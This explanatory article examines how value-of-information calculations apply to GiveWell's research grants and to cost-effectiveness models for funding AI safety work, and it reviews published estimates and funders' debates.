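The second step is slow because it runs the whole model thousands of times for each value of *Y*. Nolan and colleagues avoided these repeated runs by fixing every other input at its mean. The two inputs that ranked highest were the number of midwives the foundation trains each year and the share of a midwife's career spent outside the foundation. A researcher with a few days to spare would start with these, perhaps by asking the foundation for its training records.

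Ranking inputs one at a time can miss those that are only worth researching together. Suppose charity A yields 10 units, while charity B yields 6 for each of two independent conditions that hold, each with a 50% chance. Learning that one condition holds raises B's expected value only to 9, so a donor would still choose A, and the EVPPI of each condition is zero. Learning about both has a one in four chance of showing that B yields 12, which is 2 more than A, so it is worth 0.5 units on average. One commenter suspected that several inputs in the fistula model were versions of the same underlying quantity, and suggested valuing clusters of inputs together.

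### Errors in the estimates

Drawing shared moral weights separately for each charity inflates the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), because it creates reversals in the charities' ranking that could not happen. New Incentives and Helen Keller both prevent young children's deaths, so a higher value on a child's life should barely affect their order. Nolan and colleagues suggested adjusting their results downwards but did not know by how much.

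Helen Keller's published interval is narrow, so the inputs it shares with New Incentives cannot have varied its result by much. Even if all of Helen Keller's uncertainty came from inputs that scale both charities' estimates equally, drawing those inputs together would reduce the value of information about the pair by only about a tenth, assuming lognormal distributions. Drawing them separately is a flaw, but its effect is too small to overturn the result.

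Moral weights matter more when charities provide different kinds of benefit, and research can change them. In 2019, GiveWell valued averting the death of a child under five at 47 units. It raised the figure to 100 after a survey of people like those its charities help, according to a presentation by its programme officer Dan Brown in *How does research affect philanthropy?*. That shifts money from cash transfers towards saving lives, but GiveDirectly, which provides the cash transfers, was already too far behind in the 2022 models for such a change to affect which charity came first.

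Averaging across countries probably lowers the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), because GiveWell actually chooses among far more than five options. Errors in country estimates also partly cancel in a global average, so the estimate for each charity looks more certain than the estimate for any of its programmes. Nolan and colleagues expected the value of information to rise if the analysis used country figures and the amount of funding each programme could absorb.

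Fixing the other inputs at their means affects only the EVPPI results. It usually understates the value of research where the model divides by an uncertain cost, and tends to overstate it where the model takes a logarithm. Only a full rerun of the model would show whether midwife training would keep its rank.

The models also don't account for the possibility that they are wrong. Doing so would widen the distributions and raise the value of research that could uncover the mistake. But Nolan and colleagues also did not correct for the optimizer's curse, which would lower the value of research on New Incentives and the fistula charity, because their distributions are wide. The fistula result is more vulnerable to this correction, since it comes from three days' work.

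### What GiveWell spends on information

In its 2023 reply to the contest entrants, GiveWell agreed that simulations could help it decide which inputs deserve more research. It uses simpler models to decide whether to fund large studies, and it funds many. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 26* counts 18 grants in 2025, worth about $39 million, that aimed specifically at improving future funding decisions. GiveWell directed $427 million in total that year, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*, so these grants made up about 9%.

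That is close to Nolan's ceiling of 11.3% and eight times the 1.13% he and his colleagues recommended, but the figures cover different things. GiveWell's money mostly went to research on new or altered programmes, which the five-charity calculation excluded. Some of the $39 million also helps people directly. The grants described in the podcast include a trial of door-to-door delivery of rehydration salts in Nigeria and a survey of who eats iron-fortified flour in six Indian cities.

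An earlier trial of New Incentives, which accounts for most of the 11.3%, had already shown how much research can affect funding. In a 2019 spreadsheet, made before the trial ended, GiveWell estimated a 50% chance that the charity was less than 5 times as cost-effective as cash and only a 5% chance that it reached about 10 times. The remaining work would cost $3.85 million, and a good result could redirect $15 million a year for ten years. GiveWell estimated that the value of the information made funding this work 11 times as cost-effective as cash. The trial found that the effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and Brown reports that more than $100 million in grants followed.

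Disappointing results can also be useful. GiveWell contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a programme that subsidised seasonal migration for work. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017 and an increase of 12 percentage points in 2018, compared with 22 to 40 points in earlier trials. Brown says that without the trial, GiveWell would probably have given the programme $5 million a year.

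### Why GiveWell is testing new versions of GiveDirectly

In November 2025 GiveWell gave GiveDirectly about $4.6 million to pilot three variations of its programme (GiveWell, *GiveDirectly*, 2026). In Malawi, local businesses receive grants before households get their transfers, so that shops can stock up for the extra demand. In Mozambique, the money goes mainly to young adults in very poor villages. In Uganda, households receive cash as a new footbridge gives them access to markets.

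This looks odd beside Nolan's finding that research on GiveDirectly was almost worthless. Part of the explanation is that the comparison has changed. Nolan compared GiveDirectly with GiveWell's other top charities. GiveWell now compares its higher estimate of the programme with a separate bar for programmes that raise incomes, set at 6 times the benchmark. A lognormal distribution with GiveWell's quartiles for Rwanda, 2.0 and 4.1, has about an 8% chance of exceeding 6. Against that bar, perfect information about the existing programme would have a cost ratio of about 2.5%. (The bar uses somewhat different moral weights, so this is only a rough comparison.)

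A changed programme can be worth far more to study than the existing one because its expected value may be closer to the bar. GiveWell's best guesses are 6 times the benchmark for the Malawi version, 5 for Mozambique and 4 for Uganda. If the Malawi version has a mean of 6 and the same proportional spread as the Rwanda estimate, its cost ratio is about 17%, seven times that of the existing programme. GiveWell can expand or drop each version depending on how well it does.

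GiveDirectly says both organisations believe the variations could have two to three times the impact of its standard programme. GiveWell's best guesses are lower, at about twice the impact or less. GiveWell still values the option to expand at 12 times the benchmark, after deducting 33% for the chance that someone else would have funded the pilots.

Only the Malawi pilot is part of a randomised trial. The Mozambique pilot has no control group and surveys recipients after three months, while the Uganda pilot compares its results with earlier data on bridges without cash. GiveWell estimates a 60% chance that it will direct money to the Malawi version afterwards, 40% for Mozambique and 25% for Uganda. The weaker studies mainly test whether GiveDirectly can run the programme, and their results may not change the larger funding decision.

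### The arithmetic of an eyeglasses trial

GiveWell has published its full calculation for a trial of reading glasses among about 20,000 working-age adults in India and Kenya. According to GiveWell's *London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine* (2024), two earlier trials implied that the glasses were 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash. But those trials covered people in jobs that depend on close vision, and GiveWell's quartiles for the effect on income implied a range of 2 to 41 times. The new trial costs $4.8 million, of which GiveWell pays $3.8 million.

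GiveWell's spreadsheet uses three possible levels for GiveWell's future funding bar. In the middle case, the bar is 10 times cash and GiveWell could spend $34.4 million a year for ten years on glasses. It has a 70% chance of funding them without the trial, so its expected spending without the trial is $24.1 million a year.

Good results would add the other $10.3 million a year. GiveWell assumes this money would achieve 11 times cash instead of 10. Cash produces 0.00335 units per dollar, so the improvement is worth about 34,600 units a year. Bad results would move the $24.1 million from glasses at 9 times cash to something else at 10, a gain of about 80,700 units a year. Each change has a 20% chance in the spreadsheet. After discounting at 4% a year, the expected gains over ten years come to about 186,000 units, or 15 times cash for each dollar GiveWell spends on the trial.

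Averaging the three cases gives 14 times cash. GiveWell then deducts 20% for the risk of a misleading trial result and 10% for the chance that another funder would have funded the trial, and adds 20% for the trial's influence on others, which gives a final estimate of 13 times cash. About 70% of the value comes from the possibility of moving money away from glasses.

The spreadsheet appears to count one probability twice. The 70% chance that GiveWell would fund glasses anyway reduces both the amount of money that would move and the probability of moving it. Counting it once would double the final result to about 25 times cash. The result is also proportional to the assumed gap between glasses and the bar, which is just one multiple of cash in either direction. That looks cautious compared with a range of 2 to 41.

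This method accounts for several things that EVPI leaves out, including failed studies, limits on spending and other funders. Its weakness is that staff directly enter the probability that they will change their minds. Sempere argued in *Use distributions to more parsimoniously estimate impact* that GiveWell could calculate the chance of a new programme beating its top charities if it had a distribution for each. For glasses, the spreadsheet's three cases imply a 65% chance that GiveWell will conclude the programme clears the bar. But GiveWell separately forecast a 55% chance that the trial would find a consumption gain of at least 3%, the size it thinks glasses need to clear the bar in Bangladesh. GiveWell expects the trial's two-year results around June 2028.

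## Applying the method to AI safety grants

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its funders can't run a trial to learn whether a grant prevented a catastrophe, whereas GiveWell can wait for a trial to show whether reading glasses help people earn more.

Nolan tried once to evaluate grants in this area, in a notebook called *Long Term Future Fund 2021 Grantee Evaluations* (Nolan, 2022). The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. The notebook's variables include `value_of_existential_risk_forecasting` and `uncertainty_reduced_from_tournaments`, so at least part of the notebook probably valued forecasting tournaments by how much uncertainty they remove. Judging by the titles in *Sam Nolan's notebooks*, his later work was mostly about global health and animal welfare.

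A year earlier, in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, Sempere (2021) tried to find out whether numerical evaluation was useful for groups that aim to improve the long-term future. He did not produce estimates that could rank the groups, because he would first have had to quantify many open questions and convert every result to a common unit.

One of the groups, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, studies how to produce food after a nuclear war. It had already used Guesstimate to compare its work with AI safety, and its model gave about 95% confidence that an extra dollar would do more good on emergency food. Sempere replaced the inputs he disagreed with, which lowered the confidence to about 50%. His inputs also gave only a 15% chance that the food work would still do more good at a scale of $100 million, an estimate he thought was too low.

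Sempere reported two significant mistakes and about six minor ones in his earlier review of 24 Long-Term Future Fund grants. He kept the grant-by-grant version of that review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), private because he expected some recipients to find it unfair or stressful.

### Counting research years

The most detailed public models of AI safety programmes date from July 2023 and were made for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and trains researchers. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One unit is a year of work done now by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on making AI systems harder to fool with hostile inputs, known as adversarial robustness.

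The calculation goes from spending to research in five steps:

1. Subtract fixed costs from the budget and divide the rest by the cost per participant.
2. Multiply the number of participants by their chance of becoming researchers, with each role weighted. A scientist counts as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1.
3. Multiply by the participants' ability and by the relevance of the topics they work on.
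4. Add up the research over 60 years, with less weight on years before peak productivity, years further in the future, and years when a person may have left AI.
5. Subtract what the same people would have produced without the programme, then divide by the cost.

The simplest example has a budget of $200,000 for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, and those who do would work for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, 11.6 for the group, and 58 per $1 million.

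The full model covers real programmes, among them $50,000 of research stipends for undergraduates, a $350,000 student group at a top university, and the Atlas Fellowship, a $9 million programme for high school students. Each row of this table adds more inputs:

| Inputs included | Stipends | Student group | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 560 | 520 | 15 |
| Plus career paths and roles | 2,600 | 470 | 39 |
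| Plus ability and relevance | 18,000 | 2,800 | 340 |
| Plus productivity, leaving AI and discounting | 340 | 140 | 4.7 |

*(Research years per $1 million.)*

The estimate for stipends rises more than thirtyfold and then falls more than fiftyfold, but stipends rank first and Atlas last in every row. Much of the final fall comes from a discount rate of 20% a year. At that rate, research done eight years from now counts 17% as much as research done today. Atlas ranks last mainly because its cost per participant was high. Its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs, and the modellers leaned towards optimism where they were unsure. The model also leaves out any benefit Atlas had outside technical research.

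The modellers wanted their results to support strategic decisions, not determine them. Most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought". The weakest input is relevance, because a programme's estimated benefit can differ a thousandfold between two plausible views of which topics matter.

For comparison, the modellers estimated that paying an exceptional scientist for a year would produce 170 research years per $1 million. This assumes the scientist is ten times as able as average and works on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. One reader found that every ability setting in the code was 1 and asked where the tenfold figure for ability came from. Another asked whether the Center had changed its programmes because of the results, and whether it still used the approach. Neither got an answer, so it is unclear whether the models influenced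 any spending.

### From research to extinction risk

A year of research is only worth funding if it makes a catastrophe less likely. The Center's models don't estimate that effect, but Rethink Priorities (2023) included it in a model that compares existential risk work with global health and animal welfare. The user enters the proportion by which a project would cut the yearly risk of extinction over a few decades. Each simulation then determines at random whether an extinction event happens and whether the project makes a difference.

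In most simulations the project makes no difference, either because there is no catastrophe or because the catastrophe happens anyway. In a few, the project saves humanity, and the model credits it with all the years of human life that follow, up to a default limit of a thousand years. In others, the project backfires and causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. The default settings for AI projects include a small chance of this.

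If the user allows a longer future, 150,000 simulations are too few to show whether the average is positive or negative. Rethink Priorities found that the sign changed from one run to the next, and that the average settled only after billions of simulations. As a simplified example, suppose a project has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing it. In a run of 150,000 simulations, it would prevent extinction 1.5 times and cause it 0.75 times on average. In about one run in five, it would cause extinction more often than it prevented it, and the project would look harmful.

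Running more simulations fixes that problem, but the model still assumes that its inputs are independent. If projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would have spread quickly through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Rethink Priorities had no particular reason to expect this correlation, but could not rule it out. It also agreed with GiveWell that a simulation cannot account for uncertainty about which parts a model should contain.

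Both the Center's models and Rethink Priorities' model used software based on Squiggle.

### How the ranges combine

Suppose a grant's value is the product of several independent lognormal inputs. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add. If *w* is the width of each input's 95% interval in orders of magnitude, the width of the result is

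*w* = √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²).

Three inputs that span factors of 10, 100 and 100 have widths of 1, 2 and 2 orders of magnitude. The result has a width of √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 orders of magnitude, so it spans a factor of 1,000. By comparison, Nolan's interval for GiveDirectly spanned a factor of nine.

Most of this uncertainty comes from the widest inputs. Learning the exact value of the tenfold input would narrow the result's range only from a factor of 1,000 to about 670, while learning one of the hundredfold inputs exactly would narrow it to about 170.

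Wide distributions also put much of the expected value in unlikely outcomes. When a lognormal's 95% interval spans a factor of 1,000, the top 2.5% of outcomes contribute 42% of the mean, compared with 8% for a distribution as wide as GiveDirectly's. A modeller who trims an implausibly long tail, as Nolan and colleagues did, could therefore remove much of an AI safety grant's estimated value.

The probability of catastrophe is one input with published estimates. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median domain expert gave 3%. Adding an input with this eightfold range to the example above would widen the range of the result only from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about 1,350.

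Individual answers vary far more than medians. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, describes a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years at anything from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. If a modeller used that whole range, it would add far more uncertainty to the result than any other input.

A funder who has to decide today can use the average probability instead of the whole range if the other inputs are independent of the probability, because only the average then affects a grant's expected value. Giving the two tournament groups equal weight, for example, produces an average of 1.69%.

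### What cancels between two grants

For a simple AI safety grant, the expected benefit is *p* × *f* × *V*, where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *f* is the fraction of that risk the grant removes, and *V* is the value of avoiding the catastrophe. If two grants cost the same and one removes 0.002% of the risk while the other removes 0.001%, the first has twice the expected benefit. This is true whether *p* is 0.38% or 3%, and whatever *V* is, because both cancel when the grants are compared.

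This can make a comparison much less uncertain than either estimate. Suppose two grants share both of the hundredfold inputs above, and each has one tenfold input of its own. Each grant's value still spans a factor of 1,000, but the ratio between them depends only on the two tenfold inputs, so it spans a factor of 26. A simulation that drew the shared inputs separately for each grant, as Nolan and colleagues did with moral weights, would give a ratio spanning a factor of more than 17,000.

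A funder choosing between two such grants should therefore spend its time on what differs between them, such as how many people each would train and what those people would have done otherwise.

The cancellation fails when a shared input affects the grants differently. The Center for AI Safety applied one discount rate to all its student programmes, and the choice of rate barely changed the relative value of most of them. The exception was the student group, which ranked first at very high discount rates and tied for last at very low ones because it included PhD students, who start research sooner. Research done two years from now is worth 3.8 times as much as research done eight years from now at a discount rate of 20% a year, and 8.5 times as much at 30%, which the modellers also thought plausible.

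Cancelling *p* also assumes that *f* doesn't depend on *p*. Someone may think the risk is low because AI companies will solve the technical problems anyway. That person should also expect a grant for technical research to achieve little, but could still value a grant for emergency planning.

*p* does not cancel in comparisons with grants unrelated to AI, such as those for bed nets or emergency food, so it has its full effect on the result.

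### Information that arrives in time

The expected value of perfect information is the gain from knowing every true value before choosing. It is still an upper limit on the value of information from AI safety research, but a very loose one, because no study will reveal the true probability of catastrophe and the harm from waiting for better evidence can outweigh its value.

In the earlier example of charities A and B, a study that is correct 80% of the time raises the funder's expected yield from 10 units per dollar to 12.2. But if the study takes a year and money does 20% less good with each year of delay, waiting yields only 9.8 units, so the funder should give to A immediately. With perfect information, the funder would get 11.2 units after waiting one year, which is still better than giving now, but only 9 after waiting two.

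Staff time is another cost. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, described its shortage of grant investigators and said it expected each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year. At $30 million over 2,000 working hours, a grantmaker moves $15,000 an hour, so a 40-hour investigation, about as long as Nolan spent on GiveDirectly, would delay $600,000 of other grants. If a year's delay reduces the value of that money by 20%, the cost is $120,000. An investigation of a $1 million grant would have to raise its expected value by 12% to be worthwhile.

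That favours information that comes quickly or as a by-product of giving. A funder can make a small grant to a training programme, see whether the trainees find research jobs, and then decide whether to renew it. Coefficient Giving puts particular effort into expanding its best-performing grantees.

In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, Stein-Perlman (2026) thinks information can be worth waiting for. If a funder will have an uncertain $10 million opportunity in a year, spending $1 million now to resolve much of the uncertainty might be a great use of money. He also argues that finding new projects usually matters more than judging borderline ones. Moving $1 million to a project ten times as good as the funder's minimum standard gains $9 million of value, while rejecting a $1 million project half as good as the standard saves $500,000. He warns that many of his points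 come from reasoning rather than experience.

### The argument over an "AI safety GiveWell"

In 2025 a donor on the Effective Altruism Forum asked for public estimates of how much a $10 million donation to each AI safety charity would reduce extinction risk. In the discussion, *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, the first respondent said no. He thought anyone making such an estimate would have to make up numbers for the most uncertain inputs, that readers would disagree about those numbers, and that changing them would radically change the result. He still wanted more estimates, because making them forces people to quantify their beliefs. The only earlier effort he knew of was Sempere's from 2021, which suggests that the Center for AI Safety's models had received little attention.

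An invented input can hide wide disagreement. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, Scott Alexander (2024) asked people with experience in the field to value different goods relative to training one more technical safety researcher. The 50 valid answers varied widely, with a median of $125,000 per researcher. They also implied that improving US AI policy by five percentage points was worth about the same as 32.5 good video explainers. One commenter called this extremely implausible. Another thought "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would change the estimates drastically. After reading the survey's definition, he said he would probably still choose the videos.

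A decision can be clear even when the inputs are uncertain. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, judged that an hour watching its videos could be worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour reading its website. Even at the lowest value, the videos cost no more per adjusted hour than other programmes it considered worthwhile, so a rough model was enough.

A former GiveWell employee who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy argued that an estimate in this field may be out of date before many donors have used it. GiveWell's estimates can draw on studies that take many years, and one he cited took eight, about two and a half times as long as ChatGPT had existed. AI safety research areas can go in and out of fashion within a few years, and an election can sharply reduce the value of a group that works with one political party. He also thought AI safety had fewer small and medium-sized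 donors to use such estimates than global health did.

Other participants pointed to incentives. Austin Chen of Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, said that large funders gain little by publishing their analyses and risk criticism if they do. He added that AI safety is a small field and that publicly criticising colleagues takes a thick skin. Sempere's decision to keep his grant reviews private fits that explanation.

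Longview Philanthropy, which advises people giving more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, replied that it does use cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. So the disagreement is more about whether strangers could rely on such estimates than whether funders can make them. In a similar discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, one commenter wanted grantmakers to do quick calculations to clarify their own views, but doubted the results would be useful as public ratings.

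One participant in the 2025 discussion suggested publishing estimates that hold only under a stated set of assumptions. This looks like the most workable proposal because it fixes the inputs that grants share and leaves readers to argue about the ones that differ.

### Newer models and current funders

Abramovitch and Chen (2025) made the next public attempt in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* They counted the minutes people spent watching each channel, adjusted for the quality of the audience and message, and divided by the channel's cost. They started with video because the data were public and easy to collect, unlike data on policy work. The measure gives little information about what viewers do afterwards. In April 2026, Chen wrote in the same forum discussion that Manifund had no other evaluations of this kind on the way.

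*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) used a different common scale, the probability that by the end of 2028 a named outsider would take a publicly recorded action that required substantial resources and relied on a project's new work. This scale can apply to research, policy and training, and donors can use the forecasts before the outcome is known. But uptake is only a proxy for impact, since an outsider can rely on work that does nothing to reduce the risk from AI.

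Funders allocate most AI safety money by other methods. Coefficient Giving expected to direct about $1 billion to AI work in 2026 from its main funding partner alone. In 2025 it directed a little over $1 billion to all causes combined, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to a page from the training programme MATS. It compares each grant's expected return with a minimum, but its staff increasingly look for gaps in the field and recruit people to start new organisations.

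The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, brings in temporary evaluators. Alexander, who has sometimes been one, wrote in a comment on Coefficient Giving's post that they investigate for a month or two and direct millions of dollars using common-sense judgments, such as whether a group seems good and underfunded. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the fund's 2026 applications closed between April and July, with decisions due between September and November.

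Stein-Perlman relies on numbers more heavily than these funders seem to, judging by either account. He quantifies everything he can and gives those figures much weight in his decisions, especially when he compares unlike goals such as better government policy and more technical research. As far as he knows, nobody outside his team works this way, and he thinks most people are right not to, because their rough calculations are often much worse than intuition. He recommends that they instead keep a list of projects of similar value and compare each new proposal with it.

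Alexander asked why several well-regarded organisations still lacked money if Coefficient Giving had so much to spend. Coefficient Giving replied that some extra spending would do good but fall below its funding bar, and that it couldn't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. Its staff also had specific information that made them doubt some of the groups the other fund had supported. A public model would miss that information unless the funder shared it.
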